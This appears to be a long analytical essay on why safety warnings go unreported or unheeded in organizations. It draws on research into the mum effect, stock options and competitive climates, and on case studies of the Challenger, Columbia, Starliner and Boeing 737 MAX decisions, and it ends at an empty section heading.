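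MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* summarizes this research for executives. In one study, researchers reviewed the records of 56 experienced software project managers and found that 60% of their reports were biased. The bias was more than twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic, so over 40% of all reports made the project look better than it was.

Bias can also accumulate as a message passes up through management, even if no single manager does anything outrageous. If two managers each independently have a 40% chance of making a message rosier, 64% of messages will be rosier by the time they reach the top.

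The same article discusses HealthCare.gov, the US government's health insurance website, which barely worked when it opened on October 1, 2013. Nobody was racing to launch a rival site, but the project had a fixed launch date and a severely cramped test schedule. Consultants had warned of many of the problems in late March, and some senior White House officials reportedly heard about the warning in April. Yet some lawmakers said Congress was told as late as September that the project was on track. A deadline alone can therefore cause many of the problems that people might otherwise attribute to competition. The case also shows that a warning can reach senior officials without the problem being fixed. Researchers call executives' failure to respond to bad news the "deaf effect".

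Experiments help show why people withhold bad news. Smith, Keil and Depledge (2001), in *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under*, varied how much damage a project's failure would do if a person said nothing (*H* in the formula), and looked at reporting both inside and outside the organization. Park, Im and Keil (2008), in *Overcoming the Mum Effect in IT Project Reporting*, examined blame and time pressure. They found that people can be more likely to report a problem to their own management when an outside supplier is responsible for it, so long as the supplier can't hide the problem completely. This makes sense if blame makes up much of *C*. It also suggests that people are slowest to report faults their own team caused, which are often the ones they understand best.

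The result on time pressure goes against the idea that deadlines discourage people from speaking up. Park and colleagues suggest that managers may get more reports by emphasizing how little time is left to correct defects before delivery. In their scenario, reporting could still lead to a repair. People have a reason to speak up by Friday if their manager says "Friday is the last day we can fix anything," but not if the manager says "We launch on Friday whatever happens."

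### Whether shares buy silence

Many technology companies pay staff partly in stock options, which let employees buy shares later at a fixed price. If the share price rises above that price, they can buy the shares and sell them at a profit. An employee who reveals something damaging about the company may wipe out that profit.

Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, looked for this effect in companies accused of misstating their accounts. Their data covered 784 shareholder lawsuits at 663 companies between 1996 and 2011, according to a summary by Posner (2016) on a law firm's blog, which gives these averages:

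| Companies | Options granted to ordinary employees, as a share of all the company's shares |
|---|---|
| Misreporting companies, before the misreporting | 2.17% |
| Misreporting companies, during it | 2.49% |
| Misreporting companies, after it became public | 1.67% |
| Comparison companies | 1.62% |
| Misreporting companies that had a whistleblower | 1.37% |
| Misreporting companies that had none | 2.44% |

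Misreporting companies where no employee blew the whistle had granted 78% more options than those where one did. Call and colleagues conclude that firms discourage whistleblowing by giving employees a financial reason to keep quiet. (The last two rows probably describe a smaller set of companies, because two groups averaging 1.37% and 2.44% can't have a combined average of 2.49%.)

These figures could have other explanations. Fast-growing companies, for example, may both grant options generously and be tempted to make their accounts look better than they are. Most of the gap between misreporting and comparison companies existed before the misreporting began, when the misreporters were granting 2.17%. A deliberate attempt to buy silence would have to show up mainly in the later rise to 2.49%, which is much smaller than the earlier gap. Call and colleagues acknowledge that they can't observe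 why employees stayed quiet. In his published discussion of the paper (2016), the accounting researcher Richard Sloan calls the evidence intriguing but largely circumstantial, and "puzzling in several respects".

Shares could also give staff a reason to protect the company. Suppose the engineer from the earlier example owns $200,000 of her employer's shares. If she reports the fault and the launch slips, the price falls 5% and she loses $10,000. If she says nothing, there is a 20% chance of a public failure that cuts the price by 40%, an expected loss of $16,000. As long as she has to keep her shares, she has a financial reason to speak. If she can sell before the failure, or if the fault would hurt other people without hurting the share price, silence costs her nothing. With options, she would lose even less by staying silent in a disaster, because once the share price falls below the fixed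 price, further falls cost her nothing.

An experiment with 211 participants, reported in Scheetz, Wall and Wilson's working paper *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, supports the idea that the details matter. It varied whether options were about to vest, meaning that the employee could soon use them, and whether they were worth anything at the current share price. When vesting was close, people were more willing to report fraud if their options were valuable, but when vesting was far off, they were more willing if their options were worthless. One possible reason for the first result is that people wanted to stop the damage to the company. Another is that they planned to sell their stock before reporting: half of the employees in the study who held options said they would sell their stock if they discovered fraud and had the opportunity. The paper also cites a 2018 study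 by Rose, Brink and Norman, in which unrestricted stock reduced whistleblowing compared with restricted stock. That fits the example, since people who can sell at any time have less to fear from a later collapse.

Colleagues' shares may matter as much as one's own. *How Rank and File Equity Compensation Affects Earnings Management* (2019), Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western's summary of their research for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports that companies giving ordinary employees more stock options did more to make their results look better, for instance by offering customers overly lenient credit. The link was stronger in companies with fewer employees, where people can more easily watch one another, and weaker in those with more independent boards. Colleagues who watch each other's effort may also notice who is about to cost them money by reporting bad news, although the study did not test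 that.

All of this research concerns financial misconduct, where the truth usually lowers the share price. An engineer's warning can keep the share price higher if it prevents an accident, but whether employees benefit depends on when they can sell their shares. These incentives can work without a contract that mentions silence, though under OpenAI's exit terms, departing employees once risked losing their vested shares if they refused to sign a promise not to criticize the company.

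### Competitive climates, rankings and bottom lines

*The double-edged sword of workplace friendship* (2024) found, in surveys and experiments, that the effect of close friendships on speaking up depends on how competitive the workplace is. Where competition was low, friendship went with more psychological safety and more speaking up, but where it was high, friendship made people more concerned about saving face, and they spoke up less. An engineer in a competitive team may find it easier to admit to a stranger that she doesn't understand a test result than to a friend she is also trying to outperform.

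Companies can create such competition by ranking their staff. Under a *forced distribution*, supervisors must spread their ratings across several grades, so they can't give everyone a good one. *Performance Appraisals and the Impact of Forced Distribution*, a laboratory experiment in which ratings determined bonuses, found that forced distribution raised productivity by about 6% to 12%. The benefit was less clear among people who had first worked without the system, and the system did harm when workers could easily sabotage one another. The experiment did not measure whether people gave warnings, but keeping quiet about a rival's mistake is a very easy form of sabotage, and in a safety-critical team it could be the most dangerous one.

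A supervisor's priorities may have a similar effect. *The Dark Side of Bottom-Line Thinking* studied supervisors with a "bottom-line mentality", who treat financial results as almost the only thing that matters. It concluded that their employees speak up less because they feel less psychologically safe. In *Can we talk?*, a three-week survey of staff at a large healthcare organization, employees who felt empowered by a good relationship with their manager withheld less bad news, especially where people focused less on the bottom line. Neither result is much evidence about the effect of rivals, because a supervisor can be obsessed with costs in a company that has no competitors.

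In *How Does Group Climate Foster or Hinder Employee Voice?*, Qian, Li and colleagues (2021) surveyed 274 employees in 58 work groups at two points in time. People in groups with a more cooperative climate made more suggestions and gave more warnings. People in groups that relied more on sanctions made fewer suggestions, but the paper's summary reports no such effect on warnings. If that holds elsewhere, an engineering team that relies on sanctions might get fewer suggestions for improving a test bench but still be warned about a faulty sensor.

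Other studies found that pressure had no significant effect on speaking up, or was associated with more of it. *Behavioral Reactions to Job Insecurity Climate Perceptions* found that a shared sense of job insecurity did not significantly predict whether employees spoke up, although earlier research had linked individual insecurity to it. The study measured only a considerate style of speaking up, so it may have missed blunter objections. In *Hearing voice and silence during stressful economic times*, a survey of 142 supervisors, those under more tension reported that their staff spoke up more to help the organization. Worried supervisors may listen more closely, or their staff may tell them more because everyone can see that the company is in trouble. The second explanation would fit Grove's and Lebel's views on external threats.

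Researchers also disagree about whether warnings harm the people who give them. Chamberlin and colleagues found that people who give more warnings tend to perform worse, but a later study is titled *Regulatory Fit Demonstrates That Prohibitive Voice Does Not Lead to Low Performance Evaluation*. Managers may be less likely to punish warnings than employees think.

### Which routes the evidence supports

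The evidence is unevenly spread across the four routes by which a culture of winning could silence people.

| Route | Evidence for it | Evidence against it, or reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking becomes riskier | Middle managers' fear at Nokia; toughness contests; friendship in competitive workplaces; bottom-line supervisors; stock options that lose value after bad news | No effect of a job-insecurity climate; valuable options sometimes went with more willingness to report; warnings may not hurt performance ratings |
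| Warnings are less likely to be heard | Nokia's top managers sidelined critics and favored people who promised more | A narrow window for repairs can encourage reports; supervisors under tension heard more from staff; HealthCare.gov had no rival |
| The danger looks smaller | Nokia's middle managers dismissed the iPhone; its top managers found it hard to accept that Symbian had no quick fix | They misjudged a commercial threat, not a physical hazard |
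| Delay seems harmful | A Nokia top manager would not admit Symbian's faults publicly, for fear of hurting sales | The feared harm was to the company, not the public |

The first route has the most evidence, but mainly for competition between colleagues, which a company can reduce without leaving its market. The evidence for the second comes largely from Nokia, and there is very little for the other two. Researchers would need to know what people believed about a hazard before anyone knew the outcome. Surveys about speaking up rarely cover this, though accident investigators sometimes have memos that show it.

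## NASA: the Challenger and Columbia decisions

Investigators found such memos after NASA, the US space agency, lost two space shuttles. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, and Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on February 1, 2003. Each accident killed all seven people aboard. In both cases engineers had noticed the danger and told a manager.

### What the engineers knew about cold seals

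Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the shuttle. The contractor Morton Thiokol built them in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas. At ignition, the pressure bent the joints slightly open, so the rings had to spring back quickly to fill the gap.

The rubber O-rings that sealed the shuttle's booster joints sprang back more slowly when cold. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* describes a 1985 test in which Thiokol simulated the joint opening. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the test ended after ten minutes. Thiokol told NASA that in flight the backup ring had only a slight chance of sealing once a third of a second had passed.

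The coldest shuttle launch before the Challenger accident was in January 1985, when the O-rings were at 53°F. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who inspected the boosters afterward, found that soot had blown past the main ring and turned the grease behind it jet black. That April, the main ring in a nozzle joint on another shuttle flight never sealed.

On July 31, 1985, Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering. He warned that if the same thing happened in a joint between segments, the result could be "a catastrophe of the highest order-loss of human life", and he asked for a team to work on the problem. Nine days earlier he had written that without a timely solution, a flight might fail or NASA might give the contract to a competitor. The possibility of losing the contract gave him another argument for fixing the joint, as Andy Grove would have expected.

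Thiokol set up the team in August, but by October Boisjoly was complaining that managers weren't supporting it. Robert Ebeling, a manager who worked with the team, began a report with the word "HELP!" He came to believe that Thiokol should stop shipping motors until it had fixed the joint, and he told other members of the team. When the Commission asked whether he had voiced this concern, he replied, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

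### The night before the launch

On January 27, 1986, forecasters expected about 26°F at launch time. Thiokol's engineers in Utah spent the afternoon preparing charts, and at 8:45 p.m. Florida time they joined a teleconference with the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters for NASA. Lund presented their recommendation not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F.

According to the Rogers Commission, someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, and he said he couldn't. He had been trying since October to get more data. Someone else pointed out that soot had also passed a ring on a flight at 75°F. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against it. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the night before a flight, and that the rule might force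 NASA to wait until April.

Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued their case again, using a sketch and photographs, and stopped when they saw nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the senior vice president, said managers had to make the decision. By Boisjoly's account, Mason asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Lund, Mason and two other managers then agreed to recommend launching.

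When the teleconference resumed, a Thiokol manager read the new recommendation, and Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's boss, asked whether anyone disagreed. Nobody spoke. Boisjoly testified that he had had his say, that managers were entitled to decide, and that he saw no point in doing more. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing with Mulloy and Reinartz in person, without success.

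Reinartz decided not to take the matter higher. At about 11:30 p.m. he and Mulloy called Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program manager, to tell him that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering parts of the boosters. They didn't mention the O-rings. Aldrich and three other senior officials, including the launch director, told the Commission that they had not known of Thiokol's objections.

### How the burden of proof moved

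Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that its boosters were ready to fly. Lund said he changed his mind because that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and his engineers could not. Boisjoly described the meeting the same way.

The *burden of proof* determines whether staff must show that a system is safe to proceed or unsafe to stop it. It matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose, using invented figures, that the data were consistent with anything from a 1% to a 30% chance of losing the shuttle. That range is a reason to wait if Thiokol has to show that the launch is safe, but a reason to go if Thiokol has to show that it is unsafe. In the second case, every test that nobody has run also counts in favor of launching. Having to prove danger therefore lowers *p* in the formula for anyone who has a doubt but no proof.

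Proving that the joints would all fail was probably impossible. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that five of them did not fail even in the cold, so such a proof would have been wrong.

Something similar happened the next morning with ice on the launch pad. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, feared that flying ice could damage the tiles that protected it from heat. The head of Rockwell's shuttle division told his managers to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell thought it unsafe to launch. One of them, by his own account, said at the meeting that Rockwell "cannot assure that it is safe to fly". NASA's managers did not take this to mean that Rockwell opposed the launch. The Commission agreed that Rockwell had been ambiguous, but it also criticized NASA for seeming to require a contractor to prove the launch unsafe.

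McDonald alerted the Commission to the teleconference, according to the Online Ethics Center. Thiokol demoted him after he testified, then backed down under pressure from Congress and put him in charge of redesigning the boosters. Colleagues shunned Boisjoly, who also testified. He left the company and later lectured on engineering ethics. He seems to have suffered much less for arguing with his managers that night than for telling outsiders about it.

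### Did managers gamble, or did they stop seeing the risk?

One explanation of the Challenger accident is that managers knowingly traded safety for schedule. NASA was certainly under pressure. It was aiming for 24 flights a year by 1990, although the Rogers Commission found that even the nine flights of 1985 had strained the system. The House Committee on Science and Technology concluded in its own inquiry that pressure to run NASA like a competitive business had led it to put productivity ahead of safety. The Commission also found that Thiokol's managers reversed their position at Marshall's urging, "to accommodate a major customer".

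It is harder to show that they did so knowingly. Thiokol had initially suggested waiting only until noon or the afternoon, and losing a shuttle would delay the program far longer. Even a manager who cared only about the schedule would have waited if he had believed the engineers.

Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* discusses the sociologist Diane Vaughan's book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. Vaughan argues that normalization of deviance had made the risk look acceptable to everyone involved, so nobody had to choose schedule over safety. The Rogers Commission found a long history that fits this explanation. The original design allowed for no O-ring damage.

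| Date | What engineers found | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | In a pressure test, the joint opened when it should have closed | Thiokol doubted that this would cause significant problems |
| November 1981 | Hot gas had eroded an O-ring by 0.053 inches, the first such damage in flight | Nobody reported it at the top-level review for the next flight |
| February 1984 | Two more joints had eroded rings | NASA accepted up to 0.090 inches of erosion, because a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in the laboratory |
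| January 1985 | Soot passed the main ring at 53°F | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but" acceptable |
| April 1985 | A nozzle ring lost 0.171 inches and never sealed | Mulloy imposed a formal launch constraint, then waived it for every later flight |

After each safe return, people accepted a little more as normal. Feynman compared this to Russian roulette. Even if each flight had a 4% chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would be 38%, so the 24 shuttle flights before the Challenger disaster were weak evidence that the joint was safe.

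Even the strongest opponents of the launch had accepted some of this. Boisjoly testified that he had a "comfort basis" for continuing to fly within the range of past experience. In December 1985, McDonald signed a letter asking NASA to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although Thiokol had not solved it. Brian Russell, the colleague who drafted the request, said he did so "because I was asked to do it."

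Vaughan's explanation is more convincing about why shuttles were still flying with this joint in 1986 than about the decision the night before the launch, when plainly not everyone found the risk acceptable. Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers within half an hour, without new test results, after NASA, an important customer, had reacted badly. That looks more like pressure, though years of accepting damage to the joint probably made it easier to give in.

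The two explanations call for different remedies. If managers knowingly gamble, it helps to protect people who object, punish managers who hide objections, and give someone outside the program the power to stop a launch. These measures do much less if everyone believes the damage is normal, because few people will object. In that case an organization needs limits set before a flight, a rule that unexpected damage stops further flights until someone has explained it, and reviewers who have not spent years getting used to the problem. A written temperature limit would have helped under either explanation, because Thiokol would not have had to argue for one the night before the launch.

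### Three requests for photographs

NASA had 17 years to learn from Challenger before it lost Columbia. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces the accident to a piece of insulating foam that came off the fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch and broke through the front edge of the left wing. During reentry, hot air entered the wing and melted its structure.

Engineers saw the strike on film the day after launch, but no camera had a clear view of the damage. They wanted the military to photograph Columbia in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision-making during the flight* identifies three requests for these images.

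| Date | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| January 17 | Bob Page, who led the group studying the launch film, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager | Hale contacted the Defense Department on January 22 |
| January 21 | Bob White, a manager at a contractor, asked Lambert Austin, a NASA manager, on behalf of engineers assessing the damage | Austin called the Defense Department to ask what it would take |
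| January 21 | Rodney Rocha, who co-chaired the Debris Assessment Team, asked Paul Shack, an engineering manager | Shack told him the next day that the program was not requesting outside images |

Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, asked several managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for images. They said no. She never asked the Debris Assessment Team, which was analyzing the strike. NASA canceled its request to the military for images within 90 minutes of making it.

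A contractor's manager told the assessment team's other co-chair that NASA would seek images only if there was a "mandatory need". When the Board later asked team members what that meant, most of them shrugged. The team needed photographs to assess the damage, but could get them only by first showing that the damage was serious. The burden of proof had again fallen on the people raising the concern, though this time caution would have required only some maneuvering and lost time for experiments.

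Rocha drafted an email calling the refusal "wrong (and bordering on irresponsible)". In it, he pointed to the posters around NASA that said, "If it's not safe, say so". CBS News reported that he had addressed the draft to at least 14 NASA employees. He printed it and showed it to a colleague but never sent it.

Rocha told the Board that he was unwilling to go over his managers' heads. Shack already knew of his concern, and Rocha left the decision about images to management. The next day Barbara Conte, who worked in mission operations, offered to pursue the request through her own channels. Rocha declined because program managers would still have to support it, and he doubted that his team could persuade them without definitive data. A promise not to retaliate would have done little to address either his deference to rank or his expectation that the request would fail.

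Ham also expressed a sense of futility at a meeting on January 21, when she said NASA could not do much about damage during the flight. But without photographs, nobody had a reason to start planning a repair or a rescue.

The engineers' doubts faded as their findings moved up to management. On January 24, so many engineers came to hear the assessment team's results that some had to stand in the hallway. The team had estimated the damage with a model called Crater, applying it to a piece of foam about 400 times larger than the debris in the model's database. They stressed the uncertainties but concluded that their analysis did not show a danger to the flight. They had considered including a slide asking for images but left it out. An hour later, a manager summarized the results for Ham's team without the charts, and nobody asked a technical question.

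Columbia also offers evidence for both explanations. Foam had hit shuttles before without disaster, and NASA had classed it as an accepted risk at a review one mission earlier. The Board used the phrase "normalization of deviance" in the title of one section of its report. Yet Ham had privately called the reasons for continuing to fly after an earlier foam strike "lousy", though she apparently did not see the danger to the shuttle in orbit. The Board believed that her attention had already turned to the next launch, which NASA would have to delay if those reasons were unsound.

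### Were the warnings as clear as they look now?

Warnings are easier to spot once the outcome is known. Investigators look for memos about the part that failed and rarely count the equally worried memos about parts that worked. Rockwell warned about ice before the Challenger launch, but the Commission decided that ice played no part in the accident. If NASA had stopped for every doubt of this kind, it might have flown very few missions.

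The link between temperature and O-ring damage was also less obvious at the time than it seems now. On the night before the launch, managers compared only the flights with damaged O-rings, which ranged from 53°F to 75°F and showed no clear pattern. A pattern appeared when the Commission included the flights without damage. It looks stronger or weaker depending on which joints one counts, as these figures from the Commission's flight records show.

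| Joints counted | Flights at 66°F or above with damage or signs of heat | Flights at 63°F or below | Chance that all four cold flights would be affected if temperature made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between booster segments only | 3 of 20 | 4 of 4 | About 1 in 300 |
| Nozzle joints as well | 10 of 20 | 4 of 4 | About 1 in 11 |

The first row is more relevant because Thiokol's engineers were worried about the joints between segments. But someone looking at all the damage could see a problem that happened in any weather. The 1 in 300 figure also somewhat overstates the evidence that cold mattered, because the line between warm and cold was chosen by looking at the results.

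Hindsight affects testimony too. William Lucas, Marshall's director, said he would have objected if he had known what he learned at the hearings. Yet he admitted hearing on the morning of the launch that some people at Thiokol had first recommended against launching below 53°F. He did not pass this on. The launch director's statement that he would have stopped the launch deserves similar caution.

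The objection is therefore a good answer to the claim that managers should have known Challenger would explode or that Columbia's wing had a hole in it. It is a weaker answer to the criticism that they failed to find out, because the steps they could have taken did not require predicting an accident. Thiokol and NASA already had the data for the comparison in the first row, but neither made it. Reinartz could have told Aldrich about the O-rings on the same call in which they discussed the rough seas. Ham could have asked the assessment team whether it wanted photographs.

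### Starliner

In June 2024, Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts to the International Space Station on its first crewed flight. The capsule had thruster problems and helium leaks. It returned empty that September, and the astronauts came back in March 2025 on a SpaceX spacecraft (NASA Watch, 2026).

NASA chartered an independent investigation and published the results in February 2026. The investigation found that hardware failures, gaps in testing and approval, and "leadership missteps and cultural breakdowns" together put the crew at unacceptable risk, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *NASA Report Reveals the Failures That Left Two Astronauts Stranded*. Scientific American reported that NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, called decision-making and leadership the most troubling failure.

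Part of the pressure this time came from NASA's goal of keeping two companies able to carry astronauts. Particle.news' *NASA Releases Starliner Test Findings, Declares Type A Mishap* reports that Isaacman said this goal had influenced engineering and operational decisions. If Starliner failed, only SpaceX would be left. But SpaceX also gave NASA a way to bring the crew home without relying on a capsule it doubted, which made caution much easier than it had been in 1986.

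The evidence on dissent is weaker. The Machine Herald's *NASA's Starliner Investigation Finds 61 Failures Across Engineering, Leadership, and Culture* (2026), an article written by an AI model, lists suppressed dissent and a culture of mistrust among the investigation's findings. This article alone is not enough to conclude that Starliner's engineers were treated the same way as Boisjoly or Rocha.

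NASA's response to near misses had changed, however. In the early 1980s, its booster managers had not logged O-ring erosion as an anomaly. It classed Starliner's crewed flight as a Type A mishap, the same category as Challenger and Columbia, although nobody died. But the classification came about 20 months after launch, and the capsule had carried astronauts despite thruster problems on earlier uncrewed flights. After the first of those flights, NASA had announced that it would review Boeing's workplace culture before any astronauts flew.

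## Boeing and the 737 MAX

Boeing, which built Starliner, also makes airliners, and its main rival in that business is the European company Airbus. Two of Boeing's new 737 MAX jets crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. As at NASA, some staff had asked about the danger before the crashes, but most of their questions never reached anyone who both understood them and had the power to act.

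### The race with Airbus

Boeing launched the MAX under intense financial pressure to compete with Airbus's new A320neo, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Boeing updated the 737, which US regulators first certified in 1967, rather than designing a new aircraft.

Updating an existing aircraft can save airlines money on training, because pilots can switch to the new version after a short computer course if regulators agree that it is similar enough to the old one. Boeing made it a design objective that pilots of the previous 737 could move to the MAX without flight simulator training. In December 2011 it promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, required simulator training. Southwest ordered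 200 aircraft and had an option on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing almost $400 million on Southwest's aircraft alone. Anyone proposing a change that might lead to simulator training had to overcome that cost.

The program showed several signs of a culture of winning. Senior managers met in a room with a countdown clock to the first flight. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the program, called the clock an "excitement generator" but agreed that it was also about the schedule. After the first flight, Boeing rewarded the chief project engineer, Michael Teal, with restricted stock options. It also gave an award to the pilots who had helped win the FAA's provisional approval for training without a simulator. The goal of avoiding simulator training is better evidence of this culture than the clock and bonuses, which many well-run projects have, because it directly affected design decisions.

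The committee's Democratic staff wrote the 2020 report, and Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But readers can judge much of the evidence for themselves, because it consists of Boeing's emails and interviews with its managers.

### What the MCAS software did

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted in a different position, which made the plane less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved a surface on the tail to push the nose down.

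The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one. If that sensor failed, the software could push the nose down unnecessarily, and do it again after the pilots corrected it. Most pilots didn't know MCAS existed. In March 2016, Leverkuhn and Teal approved a redesign that made MCAS more powerful at low speeds. Hours later, Boeing got the FAA's permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.

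On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. It had developed the same fault the day before, but a third pilot in the cockpit had told the crew to cut power to the tail surface. The captain recorded the warning lights in the maintenance log but not this remedy, so the next crew never learned of it. On March 10, 2019, MCAS activated four times during a six-minute Ethiopian Airlines flight, and all 157 people aboard died.

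### Questions that stayed among colleagues

In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and described the result as "catastrophic". In its guidance, the FAA assumes that pilots react within four seconds. Boeing recorded the result in at least six internal documents, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that the company told the FAA, airlines or their pilots. Boeing said the rules did not require it to.

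At least four people who knew of the result were authorized representatives, Boeing employees whom the FAA allows to check designs on its behalf. They had a route to the regulator that most engineers lack, but none of them used it to report the test.

Other employees asked the right questions. In 2015 an authorized representative asked whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS. In June 2016, after a test flight in which MCAS worked against the pilot, a representative raised concerns, including about faulty sensor readings, but colleagues, particularly the test pilots, discounted those concerns. Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague thought it was not, unless a pilot fought the software and eventually ended up with the tail surface far out of position, which is very similar to what happened in both crashes.

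Teal said that when he approved the redesign he did not know that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that the test pilot had reacted so slowly. He relied on the program's engineers, none of whom formally reported to him, though he said "all of them worked for me."

The people who asked these questions mostly asked colleagues. It is hard to know why they went no further. They may have expected trouble, thought it pointless, or found their colleagues' answers reassuring. If they were reassured, protection from retaliation would not have helped, but a rule that the chief engineer must see every open question about a system before approving it might have.

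The clearest case of withholding information concerned a cockpit alert meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed. In August 2017 Boeing realized that the alert did not work on most MAX aircraft. An authorized representative agreed to postpone the repair until 2020. Boeing drafted a notice to airlines but did not send it. By the time of the Lion Air crash, it had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault. Boeing did not class the alert as critical to safety, which may have made the delay seem acceptable.

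### The airspeed proposal

Aircraft normally measure airspeed with small external tubes, which can fail. Boeing's 787 also had *synthetic airspeed*, an estimate computed from other data, such as satellite positioning and the angle of the nose to the air. Some engineers wanted it on the MAX too.

In February 2013 an employee discussed the idea with a pilot who worked on training, who replied that making it standard would "likely jeopardize the Program directive" on avoiding simulator training. In March 2014 an internal document recommended adding it to the 737 to help prevent pilots from losing control. One engineer later said that colleagues had raised the idea with managers three times, and that managers had rejected it because of the cost and possible effect on training. According to the Seattle Times, which the committee cites, Teal made the final decision. Leverkuhn said he first heard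 of the proposal from the press.

An engineer who had argued for the system told a Senate committee in 2020 that his manager had said in 2015, "People have to die before Boeing will change things." The quote is one person's memory from five years earlier. If it is accurate, the manager was telling him that *p*, the chance that speaking up would change anything, would be close to zero until there was an accident.

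Synthetic airspeed might not have prevented either crash. It could have given the Lion Air crew another clue that a sensor had failed, but the Ethiopian Airlines crew correctly diagnosed the problem and still could not save the aircraft. The stronger criticism is that Boeing could reject a safety improvement because of its training goal before anyone had properly weighed the benefits.

Avoiding simulator training may not have made financial sense. By January 2020 Boeing put the cost of the crashes at $19 billion, nearly 50 times the most it would have owed Southwest. Counting only these two sums, requiring the training would have been worthwhile if it cut the chance of such a disaster by more than about two percentage points. But Boeing was weighing a certain, easily calculated penalty against an unlikely disaster years away. This fits the expectation that competition gives people the least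 reason to report rare or delayed faults.

### Ed Pierson asks Boeing to stop the line

In 2018 Boeing was raising production at its factory in Renton, near Seattle, from 47 aircraft a month to 52. Ed Pierson, a senior manager there and a retired naval officer, saw exhausted employees and 38 unfinished aircraft parked outside. He thought fatigue and schedule pressure were leading people to bypass procedures, and he asked the head of the 737 program to pause production.

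| Date | Whom he told | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| June 9, 2018 | Scott Campbell, head of the 737 program, by email | Campbell replied the next morning that quality came first and the schedule after it |
| July 18, 2018 | Campbell, in person | By Pierson's account, "The military is not a profit-making organization" |
| July 19, 2018 | Campbell, by email | He was already taking action, but he did not say what |
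| December 19, 2018 | Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive, by letter | A company lawyer contacted Pierson on January 7 |
| February 19, 2019 | The board of directors | None |
| March 12, 2019 | The board again, two days after the second crash | None |
| After the second crash | The FAA, accident investigators and the transportation secretary, in seven letters | The FAA interviewed him after members of Congress pressed it to |

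Pierson retired early in August 2018, frustrated with these answers. He therefore didn't risk his job by writing his later letters, but he no longer had any authority at Boeing.

He was not the only one who wanted a pause. By early September, about 50 unfinished aircraft stood around the plant, which was about 31,000 tasks behind schedule. Some work groups asked their managers about stopping to catch up. The managers replied that a pause was impossible because it would hurt suppliers, airlines and the share price. The harm a delay would do is *D* in the formula, and here it was commercial and large. At Moody's estimate of $12 million to $15 million in profit per aircraft, a week's pause would have delayed roughly $150 million to $180 million in profit.

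Muilenburg told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that Boeing had added quality checks in response to Pierson's concerns and had reported back to him. Pierson says he heard nothing back. Asked whether Boeing had slowed down, Muilenburg said, "Sir, we did not change the production rate."

The committee found no evidence that the production problems Pierson described contributed to either crash, but the growing backlog suggests that he described the factory accurately. He was unusual in raising his concerns with someone who could stop the production line. In his first email, he wrote that he was hesitant to put his family on a Boeing airplane. Four months earlier, two employees working on MAX simulators had agreed in a private chat that they wouldn't put their families on an aircraft flown by pilots who had trained on those simulators.

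### The 2016 survey of certification staff

In November 2016, as Boeing was seeking approval for the MAX, it surveyed the employees who did certification work for the FAA, and more than 520 took part. Among the authorized representatives who answered, 39% said they had experienced "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Of those who had experienced it, 80% said it had happened more than once. A whistleblower gave the results to the House committee.

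Four months before the FAA certified the MAX, Boeing knew that about three in ten respondents to the survey had repeatedly felt pressure, even though their job was to be independent. The survey can't show how often pressure changed a decision, and people who had felt pressure may have been more likely to take part.

The FAA, which regulates Boeing, had a similar problem. In a February 2020 draft survey of its safety staff, 49% of respondents believed that nobody would address safety concerns, and 34% named fear of retribution as one reason employees don't report them. The two questions measure different things, but the results are consistent with SIOP's suggestion that people stay silent more often because they think speaking up is futile than because they are afraid. A Boeing employee who took a concern to the FAA might therefore have found staff who had also given up on getting concerns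 addressed.

### What the expert panel found

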